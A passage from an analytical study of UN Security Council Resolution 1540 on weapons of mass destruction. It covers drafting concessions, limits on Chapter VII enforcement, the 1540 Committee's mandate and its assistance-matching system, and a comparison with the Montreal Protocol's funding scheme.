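Some of the changes made for them were very small. Paragraph 9, on dialogue and cooperation, originally asked states to "counter" the threat of proliferation. After the draft went beyond the permanent members, the sponsors changed the verb to "address", a word Datan takes as a sign of preventive and cooperative action. They did not soften paragraph 10, which still begins "Further to counter that threat".

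Deleting "illicit acquisition" from the preamble mattered more, because the phrase hinted that some acquisition was lawful. The final preamble also supports treaties that aim to "eliminate or prevent the proliferation" of these weapons, where the March draft had only "prevent". But the new wording can mean eliminating proliferation while leaving existing arsenals alone, and paragraph 8, in the operative part, still has only "prevent".

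The sponsors added disarmament in two steps. The March draft cited a January 1992 statement by the Council's heads of state and government, but used only its passage on settling disputes peacefully. By 15 April the sponsors had added the statement's passage on states' obligations "in relation to arms control and disarmament", a concession in wording the Council had already approved. After the open debate they added a line encouraging states to fully carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined.

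Texts on weapons of mass destruction normally mention disarmament, so Datan reasons that the American and British drafters either thought it irrelevant or, more probably, held it back to trade later. The selective quotation from 1992 suggests they left it out on purpose, because the passage was in a document they were already citing. But that fits both explanations, and Datan cites no negotiator who admits to the tactic. The sponsors may simply have wanted a short text on terrorists and conceded when others complained.

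They also argued openly against adding more. Spain told the UN Security Council that references to disarmament would not make any nuclear power disarm sooner or any state join a treaty it had refused, and that too many would dilute the resolution's aim. Britain warned of deadlock if the text covered more issues. Spain was right that a line in the preamble would not bind any state, but its lack of legal effect was a weak reason for refusing another one. A binding duty to disarm would have had an effect, but the five states with nuclear weapons and vetoes were very unlikely to impose it on themselves.

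Developing states also feared that controls would keep useful technology from them, a complaint also made in disputes over export controls on AI chips. India told the Council that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries. The preamble of the March draft already said that non-proliferation should not hamper cooperation for peaceful purposes, and it warned against using such purposes as a cover for proliferation. After the debate, the sponsors added peaceful cooperation to paragraph 8 as well. Algeria and Iran had wanted the text to affirm a right to peaceful technology, but the sponsors did not include one.

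Some of these demands conflicted. The March draft stressed the importance of all states adopting the weapons treaties. Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objected, and the sponsors limited the wording to states that had already joined. The European Union then complained that every state should be asked to promote the treaties, and Iran criticised the draft for not requiring states outside the treaties to join. The sponsors kept the wording that suited Pakistan, which had a vote on the Council.

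### Why the location of a concession matters

After the vote, Pakistan told the UN Security Council that only paragraphs 1 to 5, which begin with "decides", created legally binding obligations. None of the edits on interdiction, disarmament or peaceful technology is in those paragraphs.

| Edit | Place in the final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Interdict" replaced with "cooperative action" | Paragraph 10 | Changes a request |
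| "Counter" changed to "address" | Paragraph 9 | Changes a request |
| Peaceful cooperation added | Paragraph 8 | Adds to a request |
| "Illicit acquisition" deleted | Preamble | Removes an awkward implication |
| Disarmament obligations recalled | Preamble | Acknowledges existing duties |
| Disarmament treaties encouraged | Preamble | Encourages compliance |

The extra time for reports and the reference to national procedures are in binding paragraphs, and they changed how governments had to carry out their duties. The disarmament lines are in the preamble, but they are still useful to governments because lawyers use a preamble to interpret the duties that follow it. Minutes after the vote, Pakistan cited three preambular paragraphs as proof that the resolution was meant only for terrorists and other non-State actors. A non-nuclear state could cite the disarmament lines in the same way,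 but they created no duty for the new committee to monitor.

New Zealand strongly supported the first reference to disarmament. Austria was also pleased with it, but told the UN Security Council it would have preferred one in the operative part.

It is hard to show that the disarmament edits won any votes. China's support clearly depended on removing "interdict", but no elected member publicly made its vote depend on disarmament. Chile said after the vote that it had wanted more emphasis on disarmament but had put the urgency of the threat first. Germany and Algeria had also wanted more but voted yes.

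On 22 April, Brazil asked for a text that kept the "delicate balance" between non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful cooperation. It voted for the resolution six days later, after the sponsors added words on all three. That autumn, in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, Brazil said the resolution had failed to reflect that balance.

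## Written and spoken limits on enforcement

Brazil also lost a larger argument over Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The sponsors put the whole resolution under that chapter, and many governments feared that someone would later read it as permission for sanctions or force. The sponsors wrote several limits into the text, but their most important assurance, that the resolution authorised no coercion, appeared only in speeches.

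### The example of Resolution 1441

In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and gave it a final opportunity to comply. On the day of the vote, Negroponte, the American ambassador, told the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for the use of force. Jeremy Greenstock gave a similar assurance for Britain. In March 2003 both countries invaded Iraq. Their lawyers argued that a 1990 resolution had authorised force against Iraq, that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this permission, and that Iraq's new breach revived it. Britain held that Resolution 1441 required the Council to discuss a further breach but did not require another decision. Negroponte had left room for this argument, because he also said that the text did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

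In March 2004 Negroponte presented the draft of Resolution 1540. Even a government that was not hostile to the United States could wonder how far it could rely on an oral assurance. Iran seems to have had Iraq in mind when it told the Security Council on 22 April that follow-up "cannot be left to the subjective interpretation of individual States". Cuba had a more direct worry. It feared that some power would treat Chapter VII as advance permission to attack, and American officials had already accused it of research on biological weapons, which it denied.

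Datan describes how a government could argue that individual Council members may enforce the controls themselves, citing Chapter VII, the duty of every state to enforce domestic controls, and the American and British reading of Resolution 1441. Datan called this an extreme reading and thought it politically infeasible in 2005, but believed that political realities protected states better than legal arguments did. The legal argument would be weaker than the one on Iraq, because there was no earlier authorisation of force to revive.

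### Whether the resolution needed Chapter VII

Brazil argued that the resolution did not need Chapter VII, because Article 25 of the Charter already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. If the sponsors insisted, Brazil could accept Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs, which contain the main duties. Algeria took the same position. Benin also wanted to confine Chapter VII to certain duties, and said that the sponsors had not dispelled concerns about self-defence. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that the Council could reach its aim without Chapter VII, and Jordan said that the resolution would be just as binding without it. Nepal found the sponsors' insistence "completely incomprehensible" unless the Council wanted to keep open the option of imposing its will.

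These states were right on the narrow legal point, since the International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that Article 25 is not confined to decisions under Chapter VII. But the sponsors had another argument for using Chapter VII, which none of them made in the debate. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Without Chapter VII, a reluctant government could have called Resolution 1540 interference in its domestic affairs, because the resolution requires parliaments to make certain acts crimes.

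The sponsors and France, which was about to join them, gave other reasons for using Chapter VII. Spain wanted the resolution to be unmistakably binding and to send a strong political message. It asked why Chapter VII had been suitable for Resolution 1373 on terrorism but not for this one. Britain said that any other basis would "send an odd message" about a threat to peace, and that Chapter VII would give governments more authority at home to introduce strict controls. France acknowledged "widespread misgivings" about the use of force and thought the new committee could ease them by giving states due process.

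Chile accepted Chapter VII but asked for the text to state explicitly that its provisions did not include enforcement action. The sponsors would have given up little by agreeing if their spoken assurances were sincere. They did not add the statement, and nobody explained the refusal in the public meetings. Perhaps they feared that it would weaken the resolution's message, or that opponents of interdiction would quote it.

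They could also have cited a narrower part of the Charter. Hinojosa Martínez, a legal scholar, notes that since 1968 the Council has usually cited Chapter VII as a whole. An exception is Resolution 1718 of October 2006, on North Korea, where the Council specified Article 41, which covers only measures short of force.

Resolution 1540's basis in Chapter VII does not give any state a right to use force. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst explain that the Council has to authorise force explicitly, often by allowing states to use "all necessary means", and they find no such language in the resolution. The nearest phrase is in the preamble, which reaffirms the need to combat terrorist threats "by all means, in accordance with the Charter". Pakistan had specifically cited the words "to combat by all means" as grounds for fear, but the sponsors kept them. Because the phrase is in the preamble and refers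 back to the Charter, it is a weak basis for claiming authorisation, though a government looking for a pretext might still quote it.

### Limits in the text

The final text of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) gives states discretion over how they legislate. Paragraph 2 requires them to adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws "in accordance with their national procedures". As France described it, the Council sets goals and each state chooses its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. States must still legislate, so a government is in breach if its parliament rejects the bill, even if the parliament followed its procedures properly. The resolution also does not specify who judges whether a law is appropriate and effective, terms that Switzerland had called imprecise before the vote.

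Paragraph 5, the savings clause, bars any interpretation of the resolution's obligations that would conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. It also leaves the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons unchanged. Because the paragraph begins with "Decides", it is a binding rule of interpretation. Without it, the new rules might have prevailed over the treaties in a conflict, under Article 103 of the Charter.

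But the clause covers only three treaties. It does not mention the law of the sea, which Cuba cared about, and it does not restrict enforcement. It also does little for India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the nuclear treaty. Their protection comes from phrases elsewhere, such as paragraph 8's reference to treaties "to which they are parties".

The definitions are in a footnote headed "for the purpose of this resolution only", which the sponsors intended to keep states from using them in other negotiations. Datan doubts that this will fully work, because the Council's authority may lead others to cite the definitions anyway. The heading also does not narrow the duties in the resolution itself. "Related materials", for example, includes items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst warn that this could bring in dual-use goods controlled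 under arrangements that many states have not joined. Pakistan made the same complaint about lists drawn up by closed groups.

A single word in the preamble, "henceforth", protects against retroactive use of the resolution. Pakistan, which told the Council on 22 April that it had recently dismantled a proliferation network involving its own nationals, had an obvious interest in this protection. The binding paragraphs set out what states "shall" do, which also points to the future, so a court would probably reach the same result without "henceforth". In the debate, the United States also described the draft as a standard for future conduct that did not judge past actions.

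Paragraph 4 limits the committee to two years and requires it to report to the Council. The committee cannot impose sanctions, though the text does not expressly rule out that role. France and the United States announced in their speeches that the committee would act only by consensus, a rule that does not appear in the text. This rule strongly protects states because any one of the fifteen members can block a finding against them.

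Governments disagreed about what the committee was for. Pakistan said the sponsors had promised that it would "merely collate and submit" states' reports. Russia expected it to analyse them, and Britain wanted it to help states compare experiences and find out where they needed technical help. Pakistan also mentioned informal papers suggesting that the committee might ask countries why they had not joined the nuclear treaty. Five months after the vote, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst were unsure whether the Council had settled these differences.

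Paragraph 11 is the hardest to classify. In it, the Council says it intends to monitor implementation closely and "to take further decisions which may be required to this end". Commenting on the same provision in the draft, Pakistan said later decisions could extend the resolution beyond non-State actors or authorise coercion. Germany read the paragraph as a safeguard and told the Council after the vote that any enforcement would need a specific further decision by the Council as a whole.

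The wording of paragraph 11 allows both readings. It mentions decisions, whereas the British argument on Iraq had relied on a duty only to discuss. But it does not rule out states acting before the Council has decided anything. Two and a half years later, in Resolution 1718, the Council used firmer wording, underlining that "further decisions will be required" if additional measures became necessary. Germany's reading is still the better one, because it agrees with the general rule that force needs explicit authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, a rule to which paragraph 11 adds little.

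### Assurances on the record

Britain stated the clearest limit on coercion in its speech of 22 April. Its delegate said that the draft did not authorise enforcement action against states, or against non-state actors on another country's territory, and that any such action "would require a new Council decision". The United States said the draft was "not about enforcement". Spain said the draft did not give unlimited authority for coercive measures, including force.

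Pakistan complained in the same debate that the sponsors had publicly given several assurances during the informal consultations but were reluctant to put most of them in the text. It added that recent remarks appeared to have withdrawn some of them. The Philippines, more trusting, listed the sponsors' promises, including that the resolution would not by itself authorise enforcement, and said it accepted them "as articles of faith".

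On the day of the vote, neither Britain nor the United States repeated the assurance. Britain stressed that the obligations were binding, and the United States spoke about intercepting shipments. The Philippines, by then a sponsor, put on record that it had received assurances against automatic enforcement. Germany recalled that many speakers in the open debate, including sponsors, had said the resolution was not about enforcement, and nobody contradicted either country.

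### Pakistan's explanation of vote

Pakistan made six objections on 22 April, and by 28 April the sponsors had addressed some of them only partly or not at all.

| Objection on 22 April | Outcome in the final text | Pakistan on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| The Council may not prescribe legislation | Phrase on national procedures added | Said the Council cannot legislate for the world, and that paragraph 2 leaves legislation to states |
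| The draft targets non-State actors but burdens states | Duties on states kept | Said the preamble limits the resolution's purpose to non-State actors |
| The threat does not justify Chapter VII | Chapter VII kept for the whole resolution | Said only paragraphs 1 to 5 bind |
| The provision on further decisions is open-ended | Kept as paragraph 11 | Did not mention it |
| The committee is unnecessary and its role unclear | Committee kept, for up to two years | Called its role limited and specific |
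| The definitions are unclear | Wording kept | Did not mention them |

In its speech, Pakistan gave its own interpretation of a text it could not change further. Some of this was sound, such as the point that only paragraphs 1 to 5 are binding. Other claims went too far, such as the claim that the resolution would not impose non-proliferation obligations on states. Paragraph 3 obliges all states to set up controls "to prevent the proliferation" of these weapons, in their own facilities as well as in private ones.

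Pakistan then went beyond interpretation and declared that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections", and would share no information that harmed its national security. The resolution did not provide for inspections, so Pakistan gave up nothing by voting for it. Pakistan also hoped that states would soon negotiate treaties on the same subject and relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities".

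Others gave different accounts of what they had just adopted. Britain told the same meeting that the obligations applied "without favour" to every UN member, including the permanent five. Spain, a sponsor, said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community", minutes after Pakistan had denied that the Council could do so. Brazil still saw no need to put the whole resolution under Chapter VII.

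### How much such statements count

An explanation of vote can affect how lawyers read a resolution, though it does not amend it. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions leading to it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked. In its 2010 Kosovo opinion, the court added that the rules for interpreting treaties offer guidance, but that resolutions differ from treaties. A court may therefore need to consider what Council members said when they adopted a resolution, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN bodies and affected states.

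On this approach, the British and American assurances carry considerable weight. The sponsors gave them in a formal meeting before the vote, even though they may have wanted more freedom to act. Other members said they relied on the assurances, and no member disagreed. Pakistan's claim that the resolution imposes no non-proliferation obligations carries much less weight, because it was one state's view, other members described the duties differently, and the text weighs against it.

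The Kosovo opinion refers to statements by Council members, so an elected member can add to the record in a way that Cuba and India, which were not Council members, could not in 2004. States outside the Council have more influence through what they do afterwards, such as consistently protesting against a broad reading.

All this assumes a judge, but courts rarely interpret Council resolutions, and in most disputes the states concerned do so themselves. An assurance is then useful mainly because other states can quote it, which makes a broad reading embarrassing for the government that gave it and easier for others to reject. The invasion of Iraq had shown that a government may act despite the embarrassment. Including Chile's sentence in the resolution would not have made abuse impossible, but states would not have had to search the speeches for an assurance.

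### How long the limits lasted

The sponsors had already raised the committee's term from six months to two years before the vote. The Council has since extended it six times, in these resolutions:

| Resolution | Adopted | Committee's term ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 | 28 April 2004 | April 2006 |
| 1673 | 27 April 2006 | April 2008 |
| 1810 | 25 April 2008 | April 2011 |
| 1977 | 20 April 2011 | April 2021 |
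| 2572 | 22 April 2021 | February 2022 |
| 2622 | 25 February 2022 | November 2022 |
| 2663 | 30 November 2022 | November 2032 |

The two short extensions gave the Council time to finish a delayed review. If the committee serves out its present term, it will have existed for more than 28 years, although the original text allowed it only two. In 2004 Germany hoped that both the committee and the resolution would have fulfilled their task after two years.

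The Council did not break a legal promise, since a body that sets a term can renew it. But states that wanted a temporary measure got very little. Egypt, Namibia and Nigeria had asked for the arrangement itself to be temporary, but the sponsors limited only the committee's term. The General Assembly adopted a treaty on nuclear terrorism in April 2005, a year after the vote, but the treaty did not cover chemical or biological weapons, and the Council left Resolution 1540 in place.

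The ten elected members that were on the Council in April 2004 had all left by the end of 2005, so none of those that had bargained over the fixed term voted on its first extension. The five permanent members were still there. Concessions to elected members generally have this weakness, because those members leave the Council and can no longer defend them there.

A fixed term still gives states some leverage, because the committee ends unless the Council votes to extend it. But the longer terms reduced this leverage, because most elected members leave the Council without voting on a ten-year mandate. The duties on states, unlike the committee, have no end date, and any permanent member can veto an attempt to repeal them.

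The assurance against coercion has lasted better. When the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, it recalled Resolution 1540 in the preamble of Resolution 1718 but took a new decision under Article 41. It did the same two months later when it imposed sanctions on Iran in Resolution 1737. Britain had said in 2004 that enforcement would work this way. There is no well-known case of a government defending an attack or forced boarding by citing only Resolution 1540, although the United States has used it as political support for intercepting cargo.

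That is encouraging, but it does not prove the assurances held anyone back. A government that wants to use force usually has a stronger argument, such as self-defence. The most common breaches of Resolution 1540 are missing laws and weak export controls, which few governments would think worth a military operation.

### Whether weak enforcement made the resolution less effective

New Zealand raised this concern before the vote. Its ambassador said that if the Council meant to plug the gap in the treaties, it had to plug it tightly, because a half-measure would give "a false sense that the problem has been solved". Japan wanted the committee to advise countries on how to correct specific violations, a more intrusive role than Pakistan would have tolerated. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected some states of proliferation concern to lack the will to comply. They write that the committee can only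 report such a state to the Council, though it can at least draw public attention to the failure. Even that may be difficult under a consensus rule if the state has an ally among the fifteen members.

Threats would not have helped much with most governments, because the prospect of sanctions does not help a ministry find a lawyer who can draft an export control act. Egypt made this point when it warned against using Chapter VII for problems beyond a state's control. In the counter-terrorism committee set up under Resolution 1373, Greenstock had already avoided condemning states that fell short and tried instead to match them with expert advisers.

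The limits matter more when a government can comply but chooses not to. The Council can still act against it, but each case needs nine votes and no veto, so an ally of a permanent member is fairly safe. Automatic penalties would have closed this gap in theory, but they would have needed China's consent, and China had refused to accept even the word "interdict" in a non-binding paragraph.

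## Pairing new duties with assistance

In paragraph 7 of Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council recognises that some states "may require assistance" and invites states "in a position to do so" to offer it. They should do so in response to specific requests from states that lack the laws, experience or resources to comply.

In Resolution 1540, the Council "decides" that every state shall pass laws and set up controls, but it only "invites" richer states to help, so no state is obliged to pay for that help. A state whose request gets no reply still has to comply. Its best defence is to argue that the resolution requires "appropriate" controls, and that controls it cannot afford are not appropriate.

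More states needed assistance than the Council's original wording suggested. In 2004 the Council wrote of "some" states, but in Resolution 2663 of November 2022 it recognised that "many" still required assistance. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) pointed this out to member states at an open briefing that October.

### How a request becomes a project

UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, publishes a guide for governments that want help. Together with the 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, it describes a process with five steps:

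1. The government decides what kind of help it wants. The committee can itself help with national reports, action plans and the wording of requests. For legal drafting, equipment or training, the government asks the committee to find a provider.
2. Officials fill in a template. They state the aim, describe the help in detail, list any related projects and identify the paragraph of the resolution that the help would serve.
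3. The country's mission in New York sends the request to the committee's chair. The government can also include it in a national report or action plan.
4. The committee circulates the request to states and organisations that have offered assistance.
5. An interested provider replies, and the two sides settle the content, cost and dates between themselves.

A country that wanted radiation detectors for a port, for example, would cite paragraph 3(c) on border controls. A provider would also need to know which port, how much cargo passes through it, and who would maintain the detectors.

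The committee describes itself as a "clearing house". It cannot order a provider to respond, and it offers its own expertise only as far as its resources and voluntary contributions allow. Many of the providers were already offering assistance before 2004. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, ran programmes that cover some of the same duties, and a state can go to them directly. Others joined later, such as the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which UNOCT (2025) describes as an official provider since 2019.

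### The people who run it

The committee relies on a group of experts who answer governments' questions, help with requests and keep the records. The Council has allowed up to nine experts since 2012. The UN Secretary-General appoints each one only after the committee's fifteen members approve. In March 2026 the group had six members, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent research organisation, and the committee was still considering the three vacancies.

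Politics among the Council's fifteen members affects the service in other ways, which a government asking for help with a customs law cannot influence. In *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a British diplomat who works on the 1540 Committee said its members had gone through six drafts of the 2025 work programme without agreeing on any. The 2026 programme needed only one draft, partly because the British left out anything likely to cause a dispute. But by March the Council had not yet agreed who would chair its committees, so the United States, as that month's Council president, gave the 1540 Committee's annual briefing.

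UNODA has a 1540 support unit with one regional coordinator for Africa and another for the Asia-Pacific states. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Organization of American States (OAS) also have coordinators. The coordinators visit ministries, speak at workshops, and can tell a government what assistance to request. Those from all four regions first met together in May 2026, 22 years after the Council adopted the resolution.

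Within governments, the system depends on points of contact, the officials named to deal with the committee. UNODA counted 157 governments with such an official by March 2026, which left 36 without one. Haiti named its first that spring, a diplomat in New York who also follows the Security Council and one of the General Assembly's main committees. An official with that workload can forward a letter but will struggle to get customs, health and justice ministries to agree on a detailed request. The committee resumed its training courses for points of contact in 2024 after a two-year pause.

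### Who pays

The UN's regular budget, to which every member must contribute, covers the experts, but most of the assistance projects depend on voluntary contributions. The 1540 Committee's *Funding and Financing of Assistance* explains that Resolution 2663 only encourages states to contribute and names the UN Trust Fund for Global and Regional Disarmament Activities as one channel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on U.S. contribution to the United Nations* (2011) announced $3 million for that fund in a single year. The fund also supports other disarmament work, so only part of its balance is available for Resolution 1540.

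Donors often fund a particular activity instead. South Korea told the Council in August 2025 that it had helped finance a national workshop in Nigeria and a training course in Ethiopia, according to the United Nations meeting summary. Spain paid for a new version of UNODA's online course, and Germany paid for a workshop in Costa Rica.

UNODA itself has to look for money. In November 2025 it took two proposals to the Global Partnership, a donor group that the G8 countries founded in 2002. One would continue the work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific, who helps governments find assistance and depends partly on donors. The other would build AI software to help officials recognise controlled goods. In February 2026 it added a programme for small island states, and in June it was still seeking partners and donors for all three.

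### More offers than requests

The committee has published counts of requests and offers at different times, and they do not form a neat series.

| Period or date | Requests | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2016 | More than 50 states and two regional organisations | No total given |
| From the previous review to 2016 | 14 | 45 responses to these requests |
| June 2024 | 29 (Africa 14, Asia-Pacific 8, Latin America and the Caribbean 7) | 20 organisations |
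| October 2024 to October 2025 | 5 | 46 states and 20 organisations with standing offers |

The June 2024 figures come from UNICRI. Its count of requests is well below the total for 2004 to 2016, so it probably covers only those still open. At least one of the five requests in the last row came from Benin or Guatemala. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page listed requests from both countries in July 2025.

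The committee has 66 possible providers and received five new requests in a year, or about thirteen providers for each request. States may still have to wait for help, because a government or agency that makes a standing offer says only that it is willing to consider helping with certain subjects. It has not set aside money for a particular need, such as a scanner in Cotonou.

The 2016 review showed this difference. In a statement published by the United Nations, the chair said that requests received just over three responses on average, but that the results were not as good as they should be and the system needed "substantial improvement". Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2016) similarly found that, despite the many positive replies, the committee regarded matching requests with offers of help as one of its most challenging functions. A reply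 does not always lead to a project, and these figures do not show how many requests ended in a law, a trained inspector or a working machine.

The chair also said that requests had fallen since the previous review. The need for help remained, since the committee's own records in 2016 showed fewer than half of the possible measures in place. Some governments were probably getting help elsewhere, such as from the atomic energy agency or a friendly donor, which would be good news. Others may have decided that asking the committee was not worth the trouble, and the number of requests does not show how much each reason contributed to the fall.

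### What has gone wrong with matching

Many requests have lacked the details that providers need. The committee says it has encouraged states to be more specific and wrote the template for that reason. The organisers of the 2016 review made "well-developed assistance requests" one of its themes. This is somewhat circular, because a government that can list its legal gaps, name the relevant paragraph and specify the equipment has already done some of the work it needs help with. The experts can help with the request, but there are only six for 193 states.

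Speed has been another problem. The Council told the committee to review the matching system in 2022, and the committee finished in November 2024. The chair said the changes should make it faster to share requests, process responses and deliver help, which suggests that all three had been slow. There were only five requests in the following year, so it is too early to judge the result.

Funding is a bigger problem than either. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), the formal report of that year's review, found that the committee needed more capacity to respond to requests "for which dedicated funding support is needed". Equipping a border post costs far more than sending a lawyer to comment on a draft bill, and it commits somebody to years of repairs. The United Nations reported that when the Council discussed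 the review in December 2016, the UN's disarmament chief, Kim Won-soo, said the committee had greatly expanded its outreach while its capacity to respond to requests for assistance was declining.

Roman Oyarzun Marchesi, the Spanish ambassador who led the committee through the review, later regretted that it had not found better ways to match requests for assistance with providers. *AU to keep building on progress to curb WMD*, published by the African security research institute ISS Africa, quotes this remark and suggests relying more on regional organisations. The African Union had already tried this in April 2016, when it held a conference in Addis Ababa for states with open requests and possible providers. According to the report of the review, this was the first such meeting in the twelve years since the resolution was adopted. Meeting in person lets providers ask questions in minutes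 that might otherwise take months of letters between diplomatic missions.

Regional programmes also let small states share staff and model laws. The Caribbean Community, one of the two regional organisations that had asked for help by 2016, hired a 1540 coordinator to work for its members as a group. Few of these states could justify a full-time official for Resolution 1540 on their own. Most members have legal systems based on English common law, so one model law can serve several parliaments.

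### Costa Rica's action plan

Costa Rica is an example of this help in its early stages. Its government is writing a voluntary national action plan, which covers the parts of the resolution it will implement, in what order and through which ministries.

The OAS committee against terrorism led a first workshop in August 2025. UNODA ran a second with the OAS and the 1540 Committee in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026, and Germany paid for it. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and agencies attended, with the foreign ministry in charge. They turned the government's priorities into specific measures for the plan. Afterwards, staff from DHL, the German logistics company, explained how it screens shipments and customers.

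Getting 20 institutions to agree on who does what is useful, because paragraph 3 affects hospitals, ports, laboratories, banks and the police, which seldom meet. But after eight months and two workshops, Costa Rica had the material for a plan, not yet a new law or new equipment. If the plan includes a request for help, the request will go to the committee and the search for a provider will begin. The second workshop alone took at least 80 working days of officials' time, which donors do not normally pay for.

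Plans like this have become more common. The committee had 25 in April 2016, and by October 2025 it had received 48, including updates, from 39 states. They cost little to support, and a donor can see a result within a year or two. It is harder to tell how many states carried out their plans.

Liberia is at an earlier stage. Its last national report dates from 2013. In April 2026 UNODA's coordinator for Africa attended a workshop in Monrovia on the Biological Weapons Convention and discussed a new report with officials there, which would also set out what help Liberia needs most. He left them templates and guidance and offered further support. Liberia still had to write the report, request assistance and find somebody to pay for it.

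### Whose priorities

Assistance can win a government over if the new controls also do something the government already wants. The 1540 Committee makes this case in its answers to common questions, noting that projects under the resolution can strengthen customs, transport safety and public health, and that donors can build them into development programmes. It traces the idea to the 2009 review, which recognised the value of combining the resolution's duties with broader national goals.

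The controls that Resolution 1540 requires also serve a country's own needs. A customs officer who learns to check cargo declarations against the contents of containers will very rarely catch smuggled machine parts, but will much more often catch undeclared goods, guns and drugs. In a country that depends on import duties, that officer may bring in more money than the training cost. A laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous germs is safer for its own staff and the surrounding town. A trading port with a reputation for sound controls may also reassure foreign companies.

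In 2004 India objected to the Council making these rules. But in February 2026 it hosted a course on Resolution 1540 and trade controls with UNODA, the second in an annual series, for more than 20 officials from nine countries. Two of those countries, Namibia and Nigeria, had also objected in 2004. By hosting, India gains standing as a responsible exporter and closer ties with African and Asian governments. All three governments evidently consider the subject worth some of their officials' time, though this doesn't prove that they now accept the Council's authority to legislate.

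The same help can look much less generous to a government with other emergencies. The committee acknowledges that many states need capacity in areas they consider more urgent, such as development. A health ministry short of nurses may see a course on chemical weapons precursors as a favour to the country that funds it. The problem is greatest with export controls, because they mainly protect people elsewhere. A state that makes almost no sensitive goods gains little from a licensing office except compliance, and if it has had trouble buying technology under another country's controls, it may be even less willing to build its own.

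Donors' interests are visible in what they support. By a rough count, more than half of the seminars and workshops in UNODA's June 2026 newsletter dealt with export or trade controls, and the organisers included Japan, the European Union and Germany's export control office. The committee's first technical guide also covers export controls. At a March 2026 UNODA meeting on joint projects, UN agencies and regional coordinators spoke of an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment", and of the need to match proposals to stakeholders' priorities and show measurable results. A state whose main concern is securing a hospital's radiation source needs to find a donor that shares that concern.

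Export control assistance reflects recipients' needs and interests as well as donors' preferences. The 2016 review found that many states had serious gaps in their export controls. The Philippines has promoted the subject within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, where six of the eleven members now have export control laws. Governments of countries that make or tranship electronics also have commercial reasons to want to be trusted with them. The same kind of help can therefore serve one country's plans but distract officials in another, and because offers are voluntary, providers make the final choice of what to fund.

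### A duty with guaranteed money

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, ties duties to assistance much more firmly. China and India stayed out at first, partly because replacing these chemicals would be expensive and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund for developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

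The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning expenses that a country would not have had without the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million in new machinery because of the treaty, and the fund's rules deduct $300,000 that the new process saves, the incremental cost is $1.7 million. Richer parties contribute according to a scale based on the one for UN dues, and they negotiate the total every three years. For 2024 to 2026 the parties set a budget of $965 million, or roughly $320 million a year, which is over a hundred times what the United States gave the disarmament trust fund in 2011. New machinery costs far more than legal drafting, so the ratio is a poor measure of which scheme is more generous for its task. The main difference is that a country with an eligible project does not need to find a donor willing to support it.

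Developing countries also share control of the money. Seven of them sit on the fund's executive committee with seven richer countries. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

The treaty also covers cases where help does not arrive. Developing countries originally had ten extra years to meet the main limits. A country that cannot comply because funding or technology has fallen short can notify the secretariat. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and until they do, they may not start non-compliance proceedings against that country over that duty. Under Resolution 1540, a state in that position can rely only on the word "appropriate".

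The fund has weaknesses, including late payments by some contributors and arguments over which costs count. Its task was also easier in some respects, since a fund can price a factory conversion and check when it is complete, whereas export controls need staff and enforcement every year. And because the parties created the fund by negotiating a treaty amendment, developing countries could refuse the duties until the money was there, which states outside the Council could not do in 2004.

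The Council would find it hard to set up a fund like this alone. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the costs among the members, so a guaranteed fund within that budget would need the Assembly's agreement. But without raising any money, the Council could have copied the Montreal Protocol's protection for states still waiting for help. Paragraph 7 of Resolution 1540 could have given a state more time to adopt the most expensive controls once it had filed a detailed request for help and received no adequate offer.

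## The same methods in later resolutions

The Council has rarely written general rules since 2004. Wang argues that it has largely held back over the past decade because it learned from the quarrel over Resolution 1540. Sponsors have still kept using the same methods, often on a larger scale. Since 2014, some of their drafts have been vetoed and others have passed unanimously.

The later cases are an imperfect test of these methods, because only the 2014 resolution on foreign terrorist fighters placed major new duties on every state. The failed drafts on climate change and outer space would have imposed no new duties on states, and binding versions would probably have won less support.

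### Foreign terrorist fighters: sixteen days

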